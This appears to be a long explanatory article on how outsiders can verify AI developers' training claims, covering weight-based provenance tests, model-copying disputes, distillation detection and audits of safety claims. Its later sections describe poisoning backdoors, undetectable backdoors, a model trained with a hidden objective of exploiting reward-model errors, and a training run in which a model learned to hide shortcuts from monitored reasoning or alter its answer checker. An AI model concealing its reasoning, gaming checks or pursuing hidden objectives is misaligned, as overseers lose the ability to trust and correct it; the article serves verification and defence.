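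As with the tests on checkpoints, the verifier can test only text it has, and even having the original document may not be enough. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can keep a document's sensitive content without matching its wording. A change of format can also weaken the test. When Banaei and colleagues trained on papers in LaTeX, a typesetting format scientists use, and tested the same papers as text taken from PDFs, the effect was only about 35% as large. A developer who trained on reworded virology papers could pass a test on every original, and the verifier would have no list of the reworded versions to try.

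## Tracing a model's origin from its weights

Rewording a document can hide it from a memorization test, but it doesn't change which weights the training started from. If a verifier suspects that the "clean" model began as an older one trained on the virology papers, it can compare the two models' weights directly, provided it has both sets. This comparison requires no training data or help from the developer, whereas the test based on training order requires knowing when the older model was trained on each text.

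### Why related models have matching weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each turning the layer's inputs into one number. Their order is arbitrary, since swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. The random starting weights determine each unit's role. Unit 7 in one model therefore wouldn't be expected to resemble unit 7 in a model that started from other random numbers, even if both were trained on the same data. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so unit 7 keeps its role.

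The resemblance can survive very long training, and *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) offers an explanation. Some changes to the weights, such as rotating the model's internal signals and adjusting every layer to compensate, don't affect its answers. These changes don't affect the loss either, so the gradient never pushes the weights in those directions, and the model stays where its random start put it along them. The argument is exact only with unlimited numerical precision and an optimizer that treats all directions alike, which AdamW doesn't quite do. But the paper's test still finds clear matches after AdamW has trained a model on trillions of additional tokens.

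Weight comparisons detect a shared starting point, not shared data. Zhang and Goldstein confirmed this by training four small models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched even when their data differed, and models with the same data but different seeds did not. A model of the same design started from OPEN-1B's public seed would therefore probably look related to OPEN-1B, even if its developer had copied nothing that OPEN-1B learned.

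### An exact test of independence

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. The hypothesis they try to reject is that two models started from independent random weights. The simplest version works like this:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Randomly reorder the hidden units of the first model, along with their connections, and measure the similarity again.
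3. Repeat the second step T times and count how many reordered copies are at least as similar to the second model as the original was.

If k copies are, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

The test works because training was as likely to produce each reordered copy as the original. Every order of the random starting weights is equally likely, and common optimizers treat all hidden units alike, so training from reordered starting weights would have produced the reordered model. Zhu and colleagues call such copies exchangeable. The verifier can make them with almost no computation, whereas Zhang, Das and colleagues objected that membership inference would require an accuser to train many new models to learn the false positive rate.

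With 99 copies, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01. To reach smaller values without more copies, Zhu and colleagues pair each hidden unit in the first model with one in the second, choosing the pairs that make the units most similar overall. If the models are related, unit 1 should usually pair with unit 1, and unit 2 with unit 2. They calculate the rank correlation between the paired units' positions in the two models and convert it to a p-value as in the training-order test, using the number of hidden units instead of the number of passages. With 10,000 units, a correlation of only 0.05 gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

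Each layer gives its own p-value. For unrelated models, these p-values are independent because the units in different layers can be reordered separately. Fisher's method combines them by adding their logarithms. If each of 32 layers had an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

### Results on 21 Llama-style models

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models that share the design of Llama 7B and have publicly documented origins. The tests found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For Llama 2 and its descendants, the combined p-values were below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for a computer's standard 64-bit number format. One descendant, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. For models unrelated to Llama 2, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

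A test of the weights also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B. Comparing the models' answers would have been much less reliable. For example, Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but the original Llama's predictions were closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's were, even though Meta had trained the original Llama separately.

A harder check used two 7-billion-weight models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. Four versions of the test, each run at four checkpoints, gave p-values from 0.03 to 0.93. One of the sixteen was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

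The guarantee requires assumptions about only one of the two models, so a company can test a suspect's model against its own and rely on a small p-value without trusting anything the suspect says about its training. A large p-value may mean little, because a suspect can evade the test by reordering the hidden units after copying the weights.

### When someone has rearranged the weights

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for suspects who might do this. In most current language models, each block contains two sets of weights called the gate and the up-projection. Each set produces one number for every hidden unit, and the model multiplies each unit's two numbers. Someone who reorders the units has to reorder both sets in the same way, or the model will multiply the wrong pairs.

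The verifier runs both models on the same text and pairs their hidden units twice, once using the gate numbers and once using the up-projection numbers. If the suspect copied and reordered the units, both pairings should recover the same order. The test measures how well they agree:

φ = ρ( pairing from gates, pairing from up-projections )

where ρ is again the rank correlation.

This test requires no assumptions about how either developer trained its model, but its p-values aren't provably exact. Zhu and colleagues also can't prove that reordering both sets together is the only way to rearrange them without changing the model's answers. In their experiments, the scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and every related pair scored below 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

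The researchers also simulated a suspect who tries harder to hide the connection. They took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, replaced one block with a new one twice as wide, and trained the new block from scratch to imitate the old one. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the test linked the new block to Llama 2 every time.

The second test can also compare individual parts of models with different designs. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had kept. It also showed that the hidden units kept in the first layer came from throughout the original 14,336 rather than from one end. This is useful for checking a claim that a model was trained from scratch, because a developer could reuse only the most valuable parts of an older model.

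Zhang and Goldstein's test looks at embeddings, the table that gives each token a list of n numbers. It finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. For a copied model, this rotation should be close to a simple reordering of the n numbers. For an unrelated model, it should look random. If c measures how close the rotation is to the best reordering, up to a maximum of n, then approximately

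p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for the number of orders the test could have picked. When n is 896, c must exceed about 102 for the result to be meaningful.

To see whether the method still works after a change of tokenizer, Zhang and Goldstein replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B with zeros and trained the model. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the test detected no link to the original model. After 3.3 billion, c was 179.6 and the p-value was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The new embeddings probably moved back towards the old arrangement because they had to work with the inherited layers.

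A verifier shouldn't take such exponents literally, because the formula drops a constant and assumes that unrelated models differ by a perfectly random rotation. The size of the gap is more informative. On the LeaFBench benchmark, every cutoff between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ gave only correct answers.

No test covers every way of disguising a model's origin. Zhang and Goldstein say that their test might miss some combinations of rearrangements, and Zhu and colleagues couldn't list all the changes that leave a model's answers intact. Crude disguises tend to damage the model. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the embeddings, two models fell to near-chance scores on a general knowledge test, but the origin test still found an almost perfect match.

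### Fingerprints that anyone can check

Other methods summarise each model's weights in a short fingerprint and compare the fingerprints. They are faster but have no exact false positive rate, so their designers must choose a threshold by testing pairs of models whose relationship they already know.

A fingerprint's accuracy depends on the measure it uses. *FNF* (2026) reports that centred kernel alignment, a common way to compare models' internal activity, gives high similarity scores even to clearly unrelated models. On LeaFBench, according to Zhang and Goldstein, a fingerprint based on this measure was right 89.2% of the time. A much simpler fingerprint, based on how widely the attention weights vary in each layer, was right 99.6% of the time.

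Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a free tool that combines four kinds of fingerprint:

- the spread of the weights in each layer, as in the simpler method above
- the small lists of scaling factors between layers
- a direct comparison of weights sampled from the same positions in both models
- singular values, which summarise a weight matrix in a way that rotation and reordering don't change

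For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes around two minutes. It compares the result with 37 well-known base models and estimates a probability for each. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and labels anything between 0.50 and 0.90 suggestive but inconclusive. Bin Adil and Aamir set the match threshold high because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy.

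The tool's main test compared 13 models of known parentage with eight candidate parents. The tool identified the right parent every time and gave no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66.

Zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2.8%. The tool compares each suspect with 37 base models, so even at a 1% rate, about 31% of models unrelated to any of them would get at least one false match if the errors were independent. The tool's designers also warn that they fitted its probabilities to artificial examples, so its rankings are more trustworthy than the exact probabilities.

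| | Zhu and colleagues, first test | Zhu and colleagues, second test | Zhang and Goldstein | Bin Adil and Aamir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier gets | Exact p-value | Score that behaved like a p-value | Approximate p-value | Estimated probability |
| Errors in the main test | Found all 69 related pairs | None in 210 pairs | None on LeaFBench | None in 120 comparisons |
| Can it detect reordered units? | No | Yes | Yes | With one of its four fingerprints |
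| Can it compare models with different numbers of layers? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for a 48-layer model whose developer had built it from the 32-layer Mistral 7B. On the same model, Zhang and Goldstein's test showed that the developer had stacked Mistral's first 24 layers on its last 24.

Fingerprints also complement the hashes in a training record, because they can survive compression. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral 7B with the original, the sampled weights had a similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

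### Family trees and merged models

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosts nearly three million model repositories. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent. To show what a map of model parentage might look like, they compared 55 models and drew a tree with 116 links.

Such a tree shows which models are related, but similarity alone doesn't show which model was derived from which. Zhu and colleagues' method can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, and Zhang and Goldstein's can't determine which of two related models is closer to a third. In the virology example, a developer whose model matched the older one could reply that both descend from a third model that wasn't trained on the papers. The "from scratch" claim would still be false, but the claim to have excluded the papers might be true. The verifier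 would need the third model or its training records to settle that.

Merged models have several parents, and a verifier can sometimes work out how much each contributed. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average, so if y is the merged model, x₀ is the parents' shared base and x₁, x₂ and so on are the parents, then approximately

y − x₀ = β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

The parents of a merged model are usually nearly identical, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Subtracting the base model leaves only what each parent learned in fine-tuning, and these changes usually point in very different directions. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated one model's proportions from the fingerprints alone as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 its creator had published.

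The verifier has to list the candidate parent models first. When the list omitted the true parent, the calculation attributed much of the model to a grandparent, which would be misleading about how the model was made.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had released Pangu Pro MoE days earlier and said it had trained the model from scratch. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the group's evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They calculated how widely the attention weights varied in each layer, plotted the results for each model as a curve from the first layer to the last, and measured the correlation between the two curves. This method is the simple fingerprint that later did well on LeaFBench.

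The average correlation was 0.927, while most of the other pairs Yoon and colleagues tested scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They concluded that Huawei had upcycled Qwen, that is, expanded it from an ordinary model into a larger mixture-of-experts model and trained it further. For comparison, they showed that a model Alibaba had openly upcycled also kept a curve much like that of its parent model.

The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Huawei said it had developed and trained the model independently and had not based it on further training of another company's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei acknowledged using other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The Decoder reported that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy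 remained.

The 0.927 correlation is suspicious, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. Each curve has only one point per layer, and curves that change smoothly with depth can resemble each other by chance, which is why unrelated models often score 0.5 or more. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so a similar training recipe might also produce a high score. Yoon and colleagues compared only a dozen models, including Pangu, the one under suspicion, so they couldn't calculate how often an independently trained model would score that high.

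The fingerprint was a reasonable basis for asking whether Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is connected to Qwen, and Huawei's denial couldn't settle that question. Zhang and Goldstein still list the model among those of unclear origin. Testing the individual weights would give much stronger evidence. If Huawei has its earliest checkpoints, it could also let a verifier replay the first part of the training run from the random starting weights.

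### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

A similar accusation in South Korea ended within days. Upstage had entered its Solar Open 100B model in a government competition to build national AI models, which required entrants to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the rival startup Sionic AI, claimed that the model derived from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reports that he cited a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the models' LayerNorm weights, lists of scaling factors that keep a model's internal signals in a stable range.

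Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive, so lists of them point in roughly the same direction whatever their origin. For example, the lists (0.8, 1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, although one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives the Pearson correlation, which is −1 here.

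Ko's own company later repeated the comparison this way. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives these results:

| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
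| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, scored as more similar to GLM than Solar Open did on the original measure. A single comparison with a model like Phi would have revealed the mistake before Ko made the accusation.

On 2 January, without waiting for the revised analysis, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, with about 2,000 more watching online. Digital Today reports that he disclosed training logs and checkpoints. According to KoreaTechDesk, the recorded loss started high and gradually fell, while scores on a standard knowledge test rose. This is what training from scratch looks like, whereas a run that started from GLM's weights would normally begin with a low loss. Ko apologised, and Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification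 draws attention* quotes him as acknowledging that he had raised the suspicion without rigorous verification.

One of Kim's arguments was wrong, though. According to Digital Today, he said that the LayerNorm weights made up about 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. The comparison hadn't tested those other weights, so it couldn't show they were different. KoreaTechDesk describes the 0.0004% as the share of weights that matched, but Sionic AI's figures support Digital Today's version. Each of the 47 layers has two lists of 4,096 scaling factors, which add up to about 0.0004% of 100 billion weights.

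The corrected weight comparison removed the evidence for the accusation but didn't prove that Solar Open was independent, and Sionic AI says that LayerNorm weights alone aren't enough to tell. The logs and checkpoints supported Upstage's account more directly, but the reports describe Upstage presenting its records and don't describe an outsider replaying part of the run to check them. A loss curve is easy to fake. A panel of ten outside experts later reviewed the competitors' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), and Upstage advanced to the next round. Since both models' weights were available, someone could have used a test like Zhu and colleagues' second one to check for a direct connection without relying on Upstage's records.

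Another competitor, Naver Cloud, used a vision encoder, the part of a model that processes images, that closely matched one from Qwen. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%. The Pearson figure rules out the error in the Solar case. Naver admitted reusing the encoder but said it had developed the language model itself, so the remaining question was whether the rules allowed the reuse. The government eliminated the company because it had not trained the model from newly initialised weights.

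### Why distillation escapes

A developer can use distillation to copy a model's knowledge without copying its weights. A distilled model can start from its own random weights. Its hidden units then end up in an order unrelated to its teacher's, so Zhu and colleagues' tests classify it as independent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't detect distillation either. The retrained blocks in Vicuna are different because, unlike a model distilled only from answers, each one had to imitate a block's internal signals and fit the copied layers around it.

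The verifier therefore has to compare behaviour. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, assume that the verifier has the student's weights and can send queries to several possible teachers, but doesn't have the training data or know the distillation method. For image classifiers, the method has three steps:

1. Train a generator to make artificial images that the student classifies confidently. The generator also uses statistics about the training data that the student stores in its layers.
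2. Show the images to the student and to every candidate teacher.
3. Choose the teacher whose answers are closest to the student's.

On the CIFAR-10 image collection, with 100 images and four possible teachers, this method identified the right teacher 87% to 89% of the time, depending on how it measured closeness. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On the larger ImageNet collection, with three possible teachers, the method was right 75% to 79% of the time. It worked best on text-to-image models, where the researchers gave each model an empty prompt. With 50 or more images, the best measure of closeness identified the teacher of all ten students tested.

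These results come from a multiple-choice test in which the method always picks a teacher, even if the student never had one. An accusation needs a yes-or-no answer. When Shi and colleagues tested 30 pairs of image generators that way, their method was right 86% of the time with 50 images. But always answering "no" would have been right 67% of the time, because 20 of the pairs were unrelated.

The method also becomes unreliable when the student learned less from the teacher than from ordinary labels. The student's answers may then be no closer to its teacher's than to an independent model's.

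Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work, and both problems seem likely to be worse for those models. A developer might use a teacher's answers for only a small part of a huge training set. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that language models of different origins often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions, so similar answers are weak evidence of distillation.

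A company that suspects someone of distilling its model can also look for evidence in its own service's logs. The logs can show that certain accounts requested millions of answers in a pattern that suggests data collection, but linking those accounts to a particular developer takes separate evidence. The logs also can't show that anyone trained on the answers. To connect the answers to a finished model, the accuser would need something like a watermark in the answers, or the suspect's training records. The accuser also controls the logs, so an outsider would need some way to check them.

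### What a change in the weights can reveal

When the verifier has both a fine-tuned model and its parent, it can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what fine-tuning changed. Sionic AI did this for the LayerNorm weights of GLM and INTELLECT-3. More than 90% of the values had changed in the first three layers, but fewer than 10% from the fourteenth layer onwards. The comparison shows where fine-tuning altered these weights, but not what text the developer used.

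In principle, the difference between the parent's weights and the fine-tuned model's also contains information about the fine-tuning text, because it is the sum of all the updates made during fine-tuning. A verifier could calculate how training on a virology paper would move the parent's weights, then check whether the actual change points partly in that direction. The verifier could also run both models on the same text and look for differences in their internal activity. Either approach would give clues about the fine-tuning text but not a list of documents, since different datasets can produce nearly the same change.

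Both approaches need the parent model. A verifier who has only the final weights of a model trained from scratch has nothing to subtract from them unless the random starting weights are public. Even then, the difference would combine the effects of trillions of training tokens. If a developer has an audited record of pretraining but may have secretly fine-tuned the model afterwards, the verifier can use the last checkpoint in the record as the parent and study everything that changed after it.

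## Which safety claims each approach can support

Comparing weights can reveal a hidden parent model, but most safety claims concern how much computing power a training run used, what data went into it, or how the developer scored the model's answers. A developer can support a claim that something happened by pointing to the relevant part of the record. Showing that something never happened is much harder, because the developer has to account for the whole history.

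### Training compute stayed under a limit

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, if the model uses all its weights each time. A model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens therefore needs about 2 × 10²² operations. A verifier who has confirmed the recorded token count can calculate the compute this way. For reinforcement learning, the record also has to include the compute the model used to generate its attempts.

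The developer's training records cover only the run that the developer declared. Shavit's proposal also accounts for the developer's chips. If permitted runs explain all the weights that those chips logged, a forbidden run on them is unlikely. Untracked chips could still carry out a smaller run, and the more of them there are, the larger the run that the method could miss.

A limit on training compute also has to define which compute counts. In *K2-Horizon*, abandoned restarts used compute without contributing to the finished model, and other models used compute to write the synthetic training data. A developer could train a very large model in breach of the limit, distil it into a smaller one, and present an accurate record of only the smaller run.

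A verifier who has only the finished weights can count them but can't count the training tokens. High benchmark scores suggest a lot of training, but better data or a strong teacher model can produce the same scores with less. Memorization tests can show that a developer skipped data it claimed to train on, but they don't help much here because a developer near a legal limit has a reason to understate its training.

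Checking some of the rules Shavit has in mind would take both a training record and a test. For example, one rule would bar a model with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code from scoring above a set limit on certain benchmarks. The record would show whether the rule applied to a model, and the benchmarks would show whether the model complied.

### The developer excluded hazardous data

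To support this claim, the verifier has to check every stage of training and search all the declared data. How much undeclared data the verifier could miss depends on the kind of replay. For example, 46,000 virology papers of 10,000 tokens each would contain 460 million tokens, or about 5.5% of one 250-step segment of the largest *K2-Horizon* run. If the developer spread them over ten segments, they would make up about 0.5% of each. The smallest addition in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments was 5%. A replay that tolerates rounding noise might therefore miss the whole collection, even if the verifier replayed all ten segments. An exact replay of any one of those segments would reveal the difference.

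A verifier can use the finished weights to refute a claim that certain virology papers were excluded from training, but not to confirm it. Extracting a long passage from one of the papers, or a canary (a unique string planted in the text), would show that the model was trained on that paper, though finding no trace would mean little. The verifier can also measure the model's knowledge of virology, but the model could have learned some of it from permitted textbooks.

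Even with a complete and exact record, the verifier has to assume that the developer's filter recognises hazardous text and that the remaining data doesn't contain the same information in different words.

### The declared safety training took place

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and behave honestly. The claim that a developer did this safety training is one of the easiest to support with records. The safety stage is often short compared with pretraining, so the verifier may be able to replay all of it. A developer who claims to have used a safety dataset has to produce it, so the verifier can run memorization tests on it using the checkpoints from before and after the stage. These tests are less useful if the learning rate was already close to zero or if the safety training used reinforcement learning.

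A developer could truthfully claim to have trained a model on the declared safety data without making the model safer. It could use such a low learning rate that the weights hardly changed, and a replay of the training would still confirm the claim. The verifier therefore needs to read the training settings and compare the model's behaviour before and after this training.

With only the finished weights, the verifier can see that the model refuses dangerous requests but not why. The developer may have skipped its declared safety training and copied another model's refusals. For many purposes this doesn't matter, because a user cares more about how the model behaves than how it was trained. The training history matters more when a rule requires a particular procedure. Shavit suggests requiring safety work on models that would be dangerous without it, so that each developer can pay for this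 work without fearing that its competitors are secretly skipping it.

None of this evidence shows that the safety training will hold up against a determined user, or that nobody removed its effects afterwards.

### Nobody trained in a backdoor or a hidden loyalty

A hidden loyalty is a model's tendency to serve some person or organisation without the user's knowledge. Unlike a backdoor, it doesn't need a trigger. Someone who can get text into the training data can try to plant either one, an attack called poisoning.

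*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text it takes to plant a simple backdoor. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it, but 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents.

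The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Suppose that model's developer kept a record of 1,000 segments, each with 260 million tokens, but left these documents out, and the verifier can replay only ten segments.

| What the verifier does | Documents spread at random over the run | All documents in one segment |
|---|---|---|
| Replays 10 segments, tolerating rounding noise | Has a 92% chance of picking an affected segment, but one document is only about 0.0006% of it | Has a 1% chance of picking the segment, where the documents make up 0.16% |
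| Replays 10 segments exactly | Has a 92% chance of detection | Has a 1% chance of detection |
| Replays all 1,000 segments exactly | Detects the documents | Detects the documents |

Given rounding noise, the verifier would probably miss the documents in either case, since even 0.16% is far smaller than the additions that Choi and colleagues detected. Donaghy and colleagues argue for auditing every step of a training run because a backdoor needs so little data.

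However, Souly and colleagues found that when they put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model had to see more of them in total for the attack to work. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. An attacker may therefore struggle to plant a backdoor in a single step, but a segment of hundreds of steps should be long enough.

The timing of the poison also matters. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model that made it switch from English to German, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean data. A verifier who can't replay all of the training therefore has some reason to favour late segments. Fine-tuning deserves a complete check, because the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made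 little difference to the attack on a Llama model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and they write that more complex behaviours, which would include a hidden loyalty, might need more data.

Memorization tests can't find undeclared poison, just as they miss other undeclared data.

### Poison in the declared data

A faithful record shows which data the developer used, but it doesn't show that the data was harmless. An outsider could put 250 poisoned pages on the web, and an honest developer could download them, list them in its record and pass every replay. The verifier would have to find them in the corpus. If every document in the 13-billion-weight model's data were as long as the poisoned ones, the data would contain about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 would have a 1.6% chance of including a poisoned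 one.

The record is still useful if someone discovers the trigger later. The developer could search the data for it, find the poisoned pages and perhaps trace where they came from. Someone with only the weights could confirm that the trigger works but would find it much harder to explain how it got there.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

A developer can also plant a backdoor without touching the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient method, even with full access to the weights and the training data. The proofs apply to simple types of model. The dishonest developer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and cheats only when choosing the supposedly random numbers.

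A record of the data would miss this, but checking the random numbers could prevent it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply them or that several parties generate them together. Choi and colleagues' scheme, in which a hash of the dataset determines the starting weights, should also leave very little room for this kind of cheating. These solutions work best when the customer specifies the training procedure and the trainer only supplies computing power. A trainer who also designs the procedure has many more places to hide something.

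*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on what attackers can achieve through poisoning alone. Suppose an attacker wants a secret rule to decide which inputs trigger the backdoor, and teaches the model that rule only by labelling training examples as triggers or non-triggers. Training succeeds only if the model can learn the rule from the labels. A defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can then learn it too, by repeating the attacker's procedure.

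Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was as hard as a cryptographic problem. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a verifier who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists probably has none. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers.

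### Auditors with and without the training data

A verifier may not have to prove that a backdoor is impossible if access to the training data makes hidden behaviour easier to find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which are programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on invented documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other errors that appeared only in the documents.

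Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective by searching the data, testing the model's behaviour and analysing its internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging evidence for giving auditors records, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed, because the fourth team lacked the weights as well as the data, and one failed team is a small sample. A fairer comparison would give every team the weights and only some of them the data. The organisers also supplied genuine data containing documents that described the errors. A dishonest developer would remove such documents, so a real auditor would first need to establish that the record was complete.

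### Training did not penalise or reward the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. If training lowers a model's score for mentioning a shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Training on results always affects the reasoning to some extent, because a high score reinforces the steps that led to it. The developer's claim therefore has to be that no score depended on what the reasoning said.

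Google broke this rule by accident in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model's training. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

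To find the cause, Google looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. The model mentioned its shortcuts about equally often throughout that run.

Without the logs, an outsider could have detected the problem in Google's model and suspected a penalty, but couldn't have identified the cause with any confidence. They could have set the finished model tasks with tempting shortcuts and found that it concealed about a third of the shortcuts it took. But other kinds of training can have the same effect. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in which the model couldn't solve a task honestly and had to read or alter the program that checked its answer. The researchers penalised the model for talking about this in its final output, using a judge that never saw the reasoning. Such a penalty can obscure the reasoning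 too. A model might also learn to leave things out by training on another model's reasoning.

Checkpoints would have narrowed the search by showing when the concealment increased. The decisive evidence would be the scoring code and a log of the text it received. Someone would also have to read both, because a replay would repeat any mistake in the code and still match the record. Google didn't intend to apply the penalty, so even an honest developer's written statement could be worthless.

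Memorization tests add almost nothing here, because they might suggest that the model trained on a particular attempt but can't show which part of the attempt affected its score. Even with complete logs of the reinforcement learning, the verifier has to consider indirect pressure on the reasoning. For example, the developer may have chosen fine-tuning examples with tidy reasoning, or shown the reasoning to the people who rated the answers.

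### The model does not descend from a named model

The finished weights are more useful for checking this claim, that the developer didn't start from a particular existing model, than for checking any of the others. If the two models' hidden units match, the claim is almost certainly false, whatever the developer's records contain. If they don't match under a test that allows for reordered units, the verifier can be fairly confident that the claim is true, although a new kind of disguise might defeat the test.

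Records can support the broader claim that a model has no parent model at all. The verifier can rule out every possible parent, including models nobody has thought to name, by regenerating the starting weights from a public seed and confirming an unbroken chain of training from there to the finished model. The chain has to be complete because a developer could start from random weights and switch to someone else's model halfway through.

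If the suspect offers its model only through an online service, the owner of the older model can't compare weights but may be able to use the memorization test based on training order. A developer who distilled the older model could pass all these checks, so whoever writes a rule about descent needs to specify whether distillation counts.

### The training data did not contain the test questions

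Developers advertise their models with scores on public tests, and a model that has trained on the test questions may score higher than its abilities warrant. The verifier has the exact text of every question, which it often lacks for hazardous data. It can search the declared corpus for each question, or look it up in a record like Liu and Sharma's without seeing the rest of the corpus. Liu and Sharma have also opened a public leaderboard for models with certified training, so that researchers can compare results without retraining each other's models. A search for exact text would still miss reworded or translated questions.

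If the developer provides no records, test writers can still prepare for this problem. Suppose they write 400 questions, publish 200 chosen at random and keep the rest secret. A model then answers 85% of the published questions correctly and 70% of the secret ones. If the model had learned nothing from the published questions, the probability of a difference this large in their favour would be about 0.0002. The random choice makes the comparison fair, as it does with a canary.

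Zhang and colleagues object to membership inference because a published text also influences what other people write. That objection matters less here, because if the model learned the answers from an online discussion of the test, its score is still too high.

A negative result is also more reassuring than it would be for hazardous data. If the model does no better on the published questions than on the secret ones, any leaked questions probably haven't raised its score much. The largest Llama 3 model, for example, gained nothing from the practice questions that Meta added at the end of training. After a negative result, the score would still be meaningful even if the claim that the data contained no test questions were false.

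### Combining the methods on the virology model

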